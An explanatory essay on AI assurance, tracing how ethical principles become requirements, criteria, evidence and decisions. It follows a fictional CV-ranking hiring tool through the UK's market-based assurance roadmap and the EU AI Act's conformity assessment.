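# AI assurance between ethical principles and governance: what verification can and cannot establish

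## What AI assurance is and why it was placed between principles and decisions

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy, so that other people can rely on the result. It traces the word "assurance" to accountancy, where an independent firm examines a company's accounts so that investors don't have to rely on the company's own claims. For AI, the work ranges from testing a system's outputs to inspecting how its maker runs its business. Those who rely on the result include regulators, companies considering buying a system, and boards deciding whether to release one.

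The idea took hold around 2020, after organisations had spent several years writing many ethical principles for AI that had little effect in practice.

### Principles without a method

*From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) cites a list of more than 70 documents from the preceding three years that recommend principles for AI. Google, IBM, Microsoft, Intel, a House of Lords committee and a European Commission expert group wrote some of them. In May 2019 the 36 member countries of the OECD and six other states adopted a common set of principles. Three days later the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released fifteen principles that closely resemble the OECD's.

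The documents agree on a good deal. Morley and colleagues cite a review of 84 of them, in which no principle appeared in every document, but transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half. Morley and colleagues themselves use five principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice, and explicability (people can understand a system and hold someone to account for it). They call the consensus fragile because the documents use slightly different words, which may not mean the same things, and because the principles have no legal force, so a company can drop one set for another when that suits it.

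Take away explicability and the list is that of medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, thought the resemblance misleading. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a duty of loyalty; a commercial developer's first duty is to shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history, with codes that doctors rewrote after scandals, and it has ethics committees and licensing boards that turn a phrase like "respect autonomy" into rules for a ward. A doctor who breaks those rules can lose the right to practise. A software engineer whose professional association expels them can go to work the next morning. (Part of this diagnosis has dated, since the EU has in the meantime passed binding law on AI.)

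Mittelstadt's deeper objection is that "fairness" and "dignity" are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts. People can sincerely and with good reasons interpret them in conflicting ways, and these interpretations lead to different requirements. Agreement on the word therefore doesn't support any particular requirement derived from it, and each step from principle to rule to technical specification needs its own justification.

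He had some evidence that statements alone do little to change behaviour. A meta-analysis he cites found that merely having a code of ethics has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour at work; an effect appears only where an organisation builds the code into its culture and enforces it. Another study found that the code of the ACM, a large association of computing professionals, hardly affected the daily decisions of software engineers and students. Most of this research comes from outside AI, but there is no obvious reason to expect AI companies to differ.

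Morley and colleagues approached the gap between principles and practice from the developer's point of view. They cite a survey in which 79% of tech workers wanted practical resources for handling ethical questions, and interviews at five companies found developers who knew that ethics mattered but whose employers seemed to give them no tools for it. Morley and colleagues therefore called for a second phase of AI ethics that would move from the "what" to the "how". They reviewed 425 sources and sorted the methods they found by the five principles and by seven stages of development, from business case to monitoring. Developers had the widest choice of tools for explaining a system's outputs during testing, while the tools for beneficence were almost all for the planning stages. Morley and colleagues suggest that explanation tools are more common partly because explanation looks like a tractable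 mathematical problem.

Tools that developers used had other limits. *Ethics as a service* (2021) describes many of these tools as diagnostic but not prescriptive, and as vulnerable to manipulation. A team could write ethics into the business case, then remove it during coding before the system went live. The original complaint also persists. According to *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), software practitioners generally know the principles but still struggle to apply them, partly because the principles conflict.

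### Assurance as the missing stage

Even when a tool is good, outsiders have only the developer's word that it was used properly. Mittelstadt had included independent ethical auditing among his remedies, and *AI Certification* (2021) proposed certification as one way for organisations to translate principles into practice. In Holistic AI's *AI Assurance Processes*, Emre Kazim and Adriano Koshiyama describe AI ethics as having moved from a phase of principles, through one of processes, to one of assurance, whose growth will probably depend on how far regulators intervene.

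This account gets the order in which people's attention moved about right, but it comes from people with a stake in it. In *Algorithm Auditing*, Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven (2022) foresee a new industry of auditing and assuring algorithms, and the first two belong to Holistic AI, a firm that sells such services. The phases also overlap more than the account suggests, since governments went on issuing principles (the UK published five in 2023).

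In *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government advisory body, argued for assurance on the grounds that people can trust a system that does not deserve it and refuse to trust one that does. To bring trust into line with trustworthiness, according to CDEI, organisations need reliable information about whether the system is trustworthy, and they need to communicate it to people who lack the time or expertise to check for themselves.

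Some governments already rely on assessments, audits and certification to govern AI, whether or not they plan to regulate it, according to *Mind the Gap*, from CISAC, a Stanford research centre on international security. The frameworks for audits and the criteria for approving auditors are still being developed. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance* (2023) cautions that identifying and assessing a risk does not ensure that anyone avoids it; someone still has to act on the finding.

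### The hiring tool and the chain from principle to decision

The hiring tool is an invented product that reads the CVs applicants send to an employer and ranks them. Recruiters then invite people from the top of the list to interview. The company that develops the tool and puts it on the market is the provider, and the employer that buys and uses it is the deployer. The applicants, who are neither, did not choose the tool and may not know that it exists, but they are harmed if it ranks them wrongly. CDEI's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021) uses much the same case, an employer with an off-the-shelf recruiting tool, and argues that both the employer and the applicants should be able to trust the tool and may need to know what data its developers trained it on.

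Suppose the provider advertises the tool as "fair". Someone has to work through the steps below before the employer can use that claim in any decision. Both the tool and the five-point threshold are fictional.

| Stage | For the hiring tool | Who usually acts |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The tool should be fair. | Governments, companies and professional bodies that publish principles |
| Requirement | The ranking must not put women at a disadvantage. | Legislators, regulators and standards bodies; failing them, the provider, or the deployer through its contract |
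| Measurable criterion | Among qualified applicants, the shares of women and of men who reach the shortlist differ by at most five percentage points. | Standards bodies; where no standard exists, the provider or the assessor |
| Evidence | Results on a test set of CVs, records of the training data, logs from early use | Provider, deployer and assessor |
| Conclusion | The tested version meets the criterion on these CVs. | Assessor, meaning whoever carries out the audit, test or certification |
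| Decision | The employer buys the tool, or a regulator orders changes, or the provider's board delays the release. | Deployer, regulator or the provider's board |

This example illustrates Mittelstadt's point about justification. Someone chose to compare women with men and leave out disabled applicants, to count places on the shortlist rather than job offers, and to set the threshold at five points rather than two. The meaning of "fair" does not settle any of these choices, and a different choice could reverse the conclusion.

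CDEI borrows an established accounting description of the lower half of the table. An assurance engagement needs three parties (the one responsible for the subject matter, the practitioner who examines it, and the user of the findings), a subject matter that can be measured consistently, suitable criteria, sufficient and appropriate evidence, and a conclusion. Accountants normally start with criteria supplied by accounting standards, but AI assessors often have no such criteria to start with. CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) identifies the lack of commonly accepted standards as the main barrier to checking AI systems for compliance. The UK government says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". If there is no agreed limit for the gap between women and men, the assessor has to invent one or accept the provider's, and the employer then cannot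 compare the report with one on a rival product.

### What the words mean and who does the checking

Much of the vocabulary comes from product safety and trade, and ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international terminology standard, gives the formal definitions. The broadest term, conformity assessment, means demonstrating that specified requirements are fulfilled, through testing, inspection, auditing or other means. An audit involves gathering information about something and objectively evaluating how far it meets those requirements, which must be settled before the audit starts. A statement that the requirements are met is called certification if an outside body issues it and a declaration if the provider does.

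Accreditation is a formal statement that an assessor is competent and impartial enough to do a particular kind of assessment. If UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, accredits a firm and the firm certifies the hiring tool, UKAS has vouched for the firm but has not assessed the tool.

The standard also sorts the work by who does it. The work is first-party when the provider tests its own tool, and second-party when the employer tests it before buying, because the employer has a user's interest in the outcome. Third-party work requires a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the outcome. An outside consultant who acts on the provider's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work. Consumer groups and regulators who enforce consumer protection law count as second-party because they represent the users.

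People who work on AI use these terms more loosely. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) calls an assessment third-party if its assessors are external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Taken literally, this definition would include an assessment by another department of the same company. An employer who sees "third-party audit" in the hiring tool's brochure should ask which meaning the provider intended.

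The word "audit" also has several meanings. CDEI found that people use it for two different activities. The first is checking records and procedures against rules, as an accountant does. The second, the bias audit, comes from research on discrimination. The auditor submits inputs and observes the outputs, for instance using two equally good CVs, one under a white British-sounding name and one under a South Asian-sounding name. Kim and colleagues instead distinguish audit from assurance. For them, an audit examines a system's outcomes, usually after deployment and to look for fault, while assurance also examines the process behind those outcomes, continues through the system's whole life and aims at improvement. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for all of this. A workable definition that covers these uses is a systematic examination of a system or organisation against stated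 criteria, ending in a reported finding.

### How much confidence a conclusion carries

Two assessors can examine the hiring tool against the same criterion, both find no problem, and still give the employer different amounts of confidence. Accountants formally distinguish these levels of confidence in IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements. It applies to subjects such as internal controls and sustainability reports, according to IAS Plus' *IAASB issues standard on a broad range of assurance engagements* (2013). Every engagement under the standard gives either reasonable or limited assurance, according to ACCA's *Assurance engagements*.

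For reasonable assurance, the assessor collects enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and then gives a positive opinion that the tool meets the criterion. With the hiring tool, this might involve running fresh tests on thousands of CVs and checking how the provider built its test set. For limited assurance, the assessor does less work, accepts a higher risk of error, and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the tool fails the criterion. This might involve reading the provider's own results and interviewing some of its staff. A hurried buyer can easily mistake a report that the assessor found no problems for a finding that the tool works.

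Reasonable assurance is still not certainty. The level of assurance does not indicate how demanding the criterion is, so an assessor can give reasonable assurance that a tool meets a very weak criterion.

### Checking a requirement and judging it

ISO/IEC defines a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". The requirement can be detailed or general, and the definition does not require it to be a good one. Verification means using evidence to check whether a system or organisation meets a stated requirement, so it cannot establish whether the requirement itself is good.

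In an example from the UK government's guidance, a company uses an AI system to sift job candidates, and an outside auditor finds that the system favours people who live in a certain area. This may introduce bias, because home addresses can correlate with ethnicity, age or disability. If the auditor had been given only the criterion from the table, the gap between women and men, the system might well have passed. The report would then have been accurate but would not have helped applicants from other areas.

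CDEI calls the two kinds of work compliance assurance and risk assurance. Compliance assurance compares a system with an existing standard. Risk assurance asks open questions about how the system works and what harm it might do, and relies heavily on the assessor's judgement. CDEI wants the developer to explore risks internally and an outside body then to test the results. It considers independence essential for compliance assurance and optional for risk assurance. That seems backwards, or at least too relaxed about risk assurance. An interested party has some scope to bias the measurement of a gap between two groups, but much more when it decides which groups and harms to consider. *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices* makes the related point that whoever picks the kind of metric also determines how much an audit will cover and how far its ethical assessment can reach. If the hiring tool's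 provider picks the metric, much of the ethical judgement has been made before an assessor tests the tool.

### Four views, four questions

There are four main views of how assurance should connect a principle such as fairness to a decision. In the British view, a competitive market of independent assessors, backed by standards and accreditation, supplies evidence about broad principles that regulators interpret sector by sector. In the EU view, lawmakers write the requirements, and the provider of a high-risk system must show that the system meets them before selling it. The third view comes from safety engineering and uses an assurance case, a structured argument from the claim to the evidence that critics can challenge at any step. Supporters of the fourth view put independence first and hold that the value of any of these approaches depends on who chooses and pays the assessor, and on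 how much the assessor is allowed to see.

These views are partly compatible, and a single hiring tool could satisfy all four. They disagree on four questions. Can a principle such as fairness be measured without losing what people meant by it? What can tests and proofs establish about the tool before an employer uses it? Does a certificate still hold once the tool is assessing new applicants and its software has changed? And does the employer, the regulator or the board decide anything differently because of the assurance?

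## The British view: independent assessors in a competitive market

The British view is that regulators should interpret broad principles sector by sector, with competing assessors supplying the evidence. Its supporters argue that a medical scanner, a lending model and the hiring tool go wrong in different ways, so one set of detailed rules for all three would suit none of them. Sector regulators already know their own fields. They could never test every product on sale, but a market of assessors can grow with the number of products.

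The economic half of the case is that assurance would help organisations adopt AI. In a survey that CDEI ran before its 2021 roadmap, more than a fifth of the organisations that planned to introduce AI but had not yet done so named uncertainty about regulation and legal responsibility as an obstacle. An employer in that position wants someone it trusts to tell it whether a hiring tool works and is lawful. If assessors do this well, good products sell sooner, bad ones lose customers, and assurance itself becomes an export industry. CDEI's precedent was cyber security, an industry that employed 43,000 full-time workers in the UK in 2019 and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy. Its main international standard, ISO/IEC 27001, grew out of a British one.

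CDEI expected regulators to set "assurable" requirements, meaning ones specific enough for an assessor to check, so it would be unfair to call this deregulation. It also thought the market would need competing services, common standards, a trusted profession, buyers who ask for evidence, and outside researchers with access to the systems. It wanted a thriving ecosystem within five years, which puts the deadline in December 2026.

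### The five principles applied to the hiring tool

The government set out its principles in a White Paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The five principles are safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right. The White Paper left regulators to apply the principles within their existing powers. It created no new AI regulator and, at least initially, gave the principles no legal force of their own.

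In 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had made CDEI one of its own units, followed with practical guidance. It published the general introduction to AI assurance and, in March, guidance for companies that buy and use AI in recruitment, the first of a planned series on particular sectors. Hiring tools have therefore had more official attention than any other kind of product under the British approach.

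The table below shows one plausible way to match techniques to the principles for this tool. (The trade body techUK describes its own published matching in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).) The last column shows how many people in UK industry knew of each technique, according to DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study that drew on a survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries.

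| Principle | A question about the hiring tool | Technique | Familiarity in UK industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | Does the tool rank the same CV the same way twice? Can an applicant cheat it with hidden text? | Performance testing; red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail | 94%; 35% |
| Transparency and explainability | What data did the provider train it on, and for which jobs is it unsuitable? | Model card, a short document that describes a model and its known limits | 37% |
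| Fairness | Do equally qualified women and men reach the shortlist at similar rates? | Bias audit | 62% |
| Accountability and governance | Has the employer put a named person in charge of the tool, and does that person carry out the checks? | Compliance audit | 94% |
| Contestability and redress | Can a rejected applicant get a person to look again? | None of those in the survey; an assessor could send trial complaints to the employer | – |

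The best-known techniques are those businesses already used before AI. Those most relevant to an applicant's complaint, such as the bias audit, are less familiar. The techniques also work better together. For example, if a model card shows that the provider trained the tool on CVs for office jobs, a warehouse employer can learn very little from a good bias audit for those jobs.

The cell in the last row is empty because no test of the tool itself can establish whether an applicant can challenge a ranking. That depends on what the employer does after the tool produces the ranking.

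The hiring tool also shows a weakness in relying on sector rules, because recruitment, unlike finance, has no regulator of its own. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law and the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces equality law across the whole economy, and both laws bind the employer. But without a specialist regulator to define "fair" for ranking CVs precisely enough for an assessor to check, that task falls largely to guidance that an employer is free to ignore.

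### Who is in the market

DSIT estimated in 2024 that 524 firms supplied AI assurance goods and services in the UK. They employed about 12,572 people and generated £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is the value of their output minus the cost of the goods and services used to produce it. DSIT found that the UK market was larger, relative to the size of the economy, than those of the US, Germany and France.

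Few of the 524 firms are the independent assessors that the theory describes. Only 84 specialise in AI assurance. Another 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms that sell assurance among other things, and 33 are businesses that adopted AI and do assurance in-house. The count excludes universities and non-profits. If the hiring tool's provider also sold software for bias testing, it would be one of the 524. DSIT suggests that developers are the largest group because they are closest to the systems and know most about them. However, members of the public in its focus groups did not trust assurance that came only from a profit-seeking developer.

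The 84 specialists, mostly small companies, account for £0.36 billion of the total. An official study the year before found 17 specialists, so their number has grown about fivefold if the two studies counted the same way.

The foreword of DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) repeats the figure of 524, but the introduction attributes an estimate of "161 UK-based assurance firms" to the 2024 study. That number does not appear in the study, and no combination of the four groups that make up the 524 adds up to 161. It may be a narrower count, perhaps of firms with their headquarters in the UK, but DSIT does not explain it.

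The two official forecasts for 2035 also differ, this time because they rest on different assumptions. The market study's figure of £6.53 billion is based on the market growing as it did over the previous five years, even if many of the present barriers remain. The roadmap's figure of £18.8 billion is based on barriers to the wider adoption of AI coming down. Starting from £1.01 billion in 2024, the market would have to grow by about 18% a year to reach the first figure and about 30% a year to reach the second. Both forecasts come from a department whose job included promoting the industry. More importantly, market size doesn't measure the quality of the assessments, since a market could also grow by selling reports that merely reassure.

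### Three ways to vouch for an assessor

DSIT acknowledged this problem in its September 2025 roadmap. It called the quality of the services on sale "currently unclear" and listed three further barriers: too few people with the right skills, assessors who cannot get the information they need about a system, and too little joint research. Certificates in AI assurance skills already existed, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them and their quality was hard to judge. An employer choosing between two firms that offered to audit the hiring tool for bias had little to judge them by except price and reputation.

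DSIT compared three remedies, each of which vouches for something different.

Professional certification and registration apply to individuals. Certification lets people build expertise through a recognised scheme, while registration means that an authority assesses their existing skills and experience against a professional standard, as with dentists and lawyers. The employer would learn that the auditor who signed the report on the hiring tool was qualified. DSIT's model was the UK Cyber Security Council, which has defined competence for several specialisms in its field. Defining what an AI assessor has to know is difficult. DSIT's research with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, found that auditors must be able to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Firms were training their own auditors because outside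 courses cost too much or had little practical use.

The second remedy is to certify the method. The firm's procedure for bias audits, for example, would carry a quality mark, and the employer could expect two firms with the same mark to test the hiring tool in much the same way. BSI, the British standards body, already bases an algorithm-auditing service on technical standards, including one for measuring bias. DSIT worried about cost and delay. Certification under the Common Criteria, an established scheme for the security of IT products, typically takes six months to a year, and the expense deterred many firms. Certifying methods too early also risked implying a consensus that did not exist.

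The third is accreditation by UKAS, which would vouch for a whole firm. DSIT found assurance services too varied for a single set of general requirements, and there were still few standards an accredited firm could certify against. UKAS had started a pilot, but only for bodies that use the standard ISO/IEC 42001 to certify how an organisation manages AI.

DSIT put professionalisation first, mainly because it judged the market too immature for the other two. It still thought it was too early to set up a regulated professional body. It wanted to begin with a voluntary code of ethics and an agreed list of skills, and introduce a certification or registration scheme later, possibly starting with AI auditors because auditing is the more mature part of the field.

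This order is practical because people can agree that an assessor should be honest and understand statistics long before they agree on an acceptable gap between women and men on a shortlist. But it postpones the problem of missing standards, because a profession also needs something to teach and examine. Accountants sit exams on accounting standards. Without equivalents for AI, an examiner can test whether candidates know several definitions of fairness, but not whether they know which one to apply to a hiring tool.

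DSIT left the certification of AI products out of the roadmap, saying only that its approach would complement such a regime if one emerged. Even if all three remedies succeeded, the employer would know that a registered auditor at an accredited firm had examined the hiring tool using a certified method, but the tool itself would carry no mark. This is awkward because DSIT's own focus groups had shown that members of the public look for shortcuts such as certificates and kitemarks, rather than a detailed understanding of how assurance works.

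### What came of the roadmap

Nine months later, in June 2026, the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to build the profession. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, DSIT convened it for an initial term of one year. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the consortium, and Emma McGuigan, a BCS fellow, chairs it. The other founding members are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two independent experts. techUK runs an advisory group for industry.

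By the end of that first year, the consortium is due to deliver a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, a skills framework, and a statement of what information assessors need for different kinds of work. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, assessors will probably show that they follow the code through a professional register. Two other strands of work cover cross-border data standards and the long-term route to a recognised profession.

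Several of the members have a stake in the answer. Before it took on the leadership, BCS had called for AI assurance professionals to be registered, and UKAS and BSI would have more work if accreditation and standards spread. They also have the relevant experience, and it is hard to see who else could do the job. But the Ada Lovelace Institute is the only founding organisation from outside the professional and standards bodies, and none of the founders directly represents job applicants or others whom AI systems assess.

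The other main product of the roadmap is the Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national institute for measurement science. DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), gives the contract's value as £10.5 million before VAT over four years from April 2026. DSIT awarded the contract directly because, it said, for technical reasons there was no competition and no reasonable alternative supplier. The targets are modest, at three or more research outputs a year.

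The Centre is meant to make test results comparable. Suppose one assessor reports that the shortlist rates for women and men differ by four percentage points, within the fictional limit of five. If the uncertainty is three points either way, the true gap could be as large as seven, so the result doesn't establish that the tool complies. If a second assessor reports six points for a rival tool, the employer can't tell whether the tools differ or only the tests do. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists defining what a test measures and quantifying its uncertainty among the Centre's tasks. The Centre has only recently begun to choose its problems, and it asked for evidence until 9 October 2026 to help decide which to take first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*).

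NPL calls the Centre a cornerstone of the AI Assurance Innovation Fund, for which the roadmap had set aside £11 million. It is unclear from the notice whether the whole contract comes out of that sum. If it does, about £500,000 remains for other applicants. DSIT had promised a first round of applications in spring 2026. In September, techUK's *One year on* (2026) still referred to the fund "as it opens for applications".

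By then DSIT no longer existed. The Starmer government had produced the roadmap, but Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the department on his first day. According to the Institute for Government, science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, digital matters to the culture department, and AI to the Cabinet Office and a new office for the prime minister. Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had announced the consortium, kept his post and now attends Cabinet.

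Work under the roadmap has continued since the change. The consortium was still drafting its code and skills framework in September. NPL scheduled the Centre's official launch for 10 November, with Narayan and an official from the new business department on the programme. The government appears to have neither renewed nor withdrawn the roadmap as a whole.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced models. The money is about eleven times the assurance fund and is meant partly to develop technical standards. But the Institute concentrates on security risks from advanced AI, as DSIT had pointed out in the roadmap, so the new funding will do little directly to help an employer assess a CV-ranking tool.

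### Voluntary demand, unclear quality and few standards

Five years after CDEI's roadmap, the AI assurance market has grown, but most of what was supposed to support it is still missing. In September 2026 techUK, which supports the policy and helps to deliver it, described a sector with no agreed competence framework, unclear career paths and no professional body to uphold standards.

Critics can first argue that demand for assurance may be weak. No general rule obliges the employer to have the hiring tool assessed, so it will pay for an assessment only if it sees a benefit. DSIT's market study found that most buyers want assurance to protect their reputation. That motive is weak in recruitment, because rejected applicants may never learn that a tool ranked them, and harm that goes unnoticed won't damage the employer's reputation. The study also reported that UK buyers increasingly look to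 foreign legislation when seeking assurance, such as the EU's AI Act and New York's bias audit law. Some of the demand that the British approach relies on therefore comes from compulsory rules elsewhere.

techUK replies that demand is rising from every direction: investors ask for assurance evidence before they put money in, insurers take it into account, and buyers write AI governance into contracts. It gives no figures for this, and its members include companies that sell assurance, but the mechanism is credible. A large employer can refuse to buy the hiring tool without an independent bias audit. A small one, which takes the provider's standard terms, probably can't. CDEI had a better answer in 2021, which was that regulators should create demand by setting requirements that assessors can check. That answer concedes a good deal to the critics, though, since it makes the market depend on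 rules that, for recruitment, the regulators have mostly not written.

Competition raises quality only if buyers can tell good work from bad. DSIT cited a finding that 38% of the AI governance tools in one review relied on or recommended problematic metrics, and an employer without a statistician would be unlikely to notice. Careful assessors may then lose business to cheaper or more lenient ones. This is the strongest argument for professionalising assessors, and some people outside the industry accept it too. The Ada Lovelace Institute examined professionalisation with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights non-profit, in *Going pro?* (July 2025). When the consortium launched, BCS quoted Lara Groves, a senior researcher at the Institute, as saying that its research had found that a professionalised sector would help developers and deployers show that they are trustworthy,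 and would support outcomes "in the public interest".

Whether it does so will depend on what happens to an assessor who breaks the rules. The planned code of ethics is voluntary. Unless buyers or regulators insist on registered assessors, someone struck off the register could keep auditing hiring tools, much like the expelled software engineer in Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine.

The best reply from defenders of the British approach concerns standards. Methods for testing AI are changing quickly, and a government that wrote today's bias test into a certificate might force assessors to keep using it after better ones had appeared. But while the government waits, employers keep receiving reports that they cannot compare.

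In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) propose using public spending to break the deadlock. They want the AI Security Institute to help set requirements for the assurance that government buyers need, above all in critical infrastructure, and UKAS to vouch for the firms that meet them. Those firms would have a reliable customer and a mark that also impressed private clients. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the Institute would need a wider mandate from ministers. The benefits would also take some time to reach recruitment software.

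Narayan has not ruled out compulsion. In his speech of 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and recalled the factory inspectorate that Parliament created in 1833, after earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because nobody could enforce them. His precedent was a public inspectorate, which began with four inspectors, rather than a market of private ones.

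## The EU view: legal requirements checked before a system is sold

The EU has already chosen compulsion. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, obliges the provider of any "high-risk" system to show that the system meets a list of legal requirements before selling it, and tools that rank job applicants are on the high-risk list. (Legislators amended the Act in July 2026; Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the full text.)

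The method is much older than the Act. Since 1985 EU product laws have stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards, an arrangement the European Commission calls the New Approach. The law on toys, for example, in effect bans toys for toddlers from having parts small enough to choke on. Under the standard, a toy fails if a loose part fits wholly inside a small cylinder about as wide as a toddler's throat. The manufacturer runs the test, signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the toy and can then sell it in every member state.

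The AI Act applies this method to fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination, as well as to health and safety. The case for doing so is strong. The duty falls on every provider, whether or not a buyer asks for a bias audit, which addresses the main weakness of the British approach. It also protects applicants who never learn that a tool ranked them. Elected lawmakers decide what the provider must check, and the check happens while the design is still fairly cheap to change. A named company signs for the result, and a large one that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the methods sit in standards, experts can replace an outdated bias test without a new law, which partly answers the British worry about freezing today's methods.

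But the toy cylinder works partly because everyone agrees on what choking is. It is much less clear that anyone can build an equivalent test for discrimination.

### The hiring tool from classification to CE mark

The provider first works out whether its tool is high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside assessment under the product laws listed in Annex I of the Act. Others are high-risk because they serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, education, credit scoring or employment. The employment entry explicitly covers systems that analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates.

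According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, the Commission's draft guidelines say the provider should assess a system by its intended use before sale, whether or not anyone has yet used it that way. The provider can't avoid the high-risk requirements by arguing that a recruiter makes the final choice, since human oversight is itself one of those requirements. Splitting the tool into a CV reader, a scorer and a sorter probably wouldn't help either, because the guidelines treat such combinations as a whole.

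Annex III systems that pose no significant risk are exempt, for instance those that only convert CVs into a common format. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, and must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, a duty that legislators simplified in 2026 but kept. The hiring tool can't use the exemption because ranking applicants on their CVs is profiling, and systems that profile people are never exempt.

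Articles 9 to 15 then set the requirements for the tool itself.

| Article | What the Act requires of the provider | What this might mean for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand | List the groups that the ranking might disadvantage, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
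| 10, data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for biases and correct them | Check whether the past hiring decisions in the training data favoured men |
| 11, technical documentation | Describe the system and its tests before sale, and keep the description up to date | Write down where the CVs came from and how each test went |
| 12, record-keeping | Make the system log events automatically | Keep a trace of each ranking, so that someone can investigate a bad one |
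| 13, information for deployers | Supply usable instructions, with the level of accuracy and the known risks | Warn the employer that the tool is less accurate for warehouse jobs |
| 14, human oversight | Let a person interpret the output, override it and stop the system | Let a recruiter move a low-ranked applicant up |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each | Stop applicants from cheating with hidden text |

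The Act's requirements depend heavily on how the words "sufficiently", "acceptable" and "appropriate" are interpreted. None of the seven articles sets a limit for the gap between women and men on a shortlist, or specifies that the gap should be measured at the shortlist. In the chain from principle to decision, the Act supplies the requirement, but somebody else has to define the measurable criterion.

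Data protection law also limits testing for bias, because it restricts the use of "special categories" of data such as ethnicity and health. Sex isn't one of them, so the provider can compare women with men fairly easily, but it needs special permission to compare ethnic groups, or disabled applicants with others. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, restates that permission and extends it to deployers, so the employer could also test the tool on its own applicants, although it doesn't have to. The tester may use the sensitive data only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, and must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. No other party may receive or access the data. Read literally, that last condition makes it hard for an outside assessor to repeat the provider's test for ethnic bias on the same records.

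Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for developing and maintaining its products. The system must cover thirteen things, including test procedures, data management, the reporting of serious incidents and a statement of who in the company is responsible for what. The 2026 amendments let all small and medium-sized companies comply in a simplified way, an option previously limited to the very smallest.

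Once the tool is tested and the paperwork is ready, the provider carries out the conformity assessment. Under Article 43, nearly all Annex III systems, including the hiring tool, go through a procedure called internal control, which is described in Annex VI and involves nobody from outside the company. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements in the table. Finally, it verifies that its development process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation.

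The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the tool (digitally, as it is software), registers the tool in a public EU database and may start selling it. It has to keep the declaration and the technical documentation for ten years in case an authority asks for them. In ISO/IEC vocabulary, this is a first-party assessment that ends in a declaration, not a certification. An employer can easily miss the difference, because products that outside bodies have examined carry the same mark. On those products, a number beside the mark identifies the outside body, but the hiring tool won't have one.

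### What an outside body would add

Annex VII describes the alternative, assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state. The body audits the provider's quality management system, examines the technical documentation, and gets access to the training and test data. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it can demand more or run its own. Where other reasonable means of checking have failed, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters. It then issues a certificate or refuses one with reasons, and periodically re-audits the quality management system.

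For the hiring tool, the main benefit of using a notified body would be a second opinion on the choices the provider made in its own favour. The notified body could ask why the provider counted places on the shortlist and left out disabled applicants, and it could rerun the test on fresh CVs. It could not decide that five percentage points was too much unless a law or standard set a limit.

Among the Annex III systems, only biometric ones currently involve notified bodies. Their providers can choose internal control instead if they have fully applied harmonised standards, but must go to a notified body if the standards don't exist or they have applied only some of them. For AI in products such as medical devices, the product law sets the assessment procedure. Legislators stressed in 2026 that this doesn't automatically mean an outside assessment of every product containing high-risk AI, since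 some product laws let manufacturers rely on harmonised standards instead.

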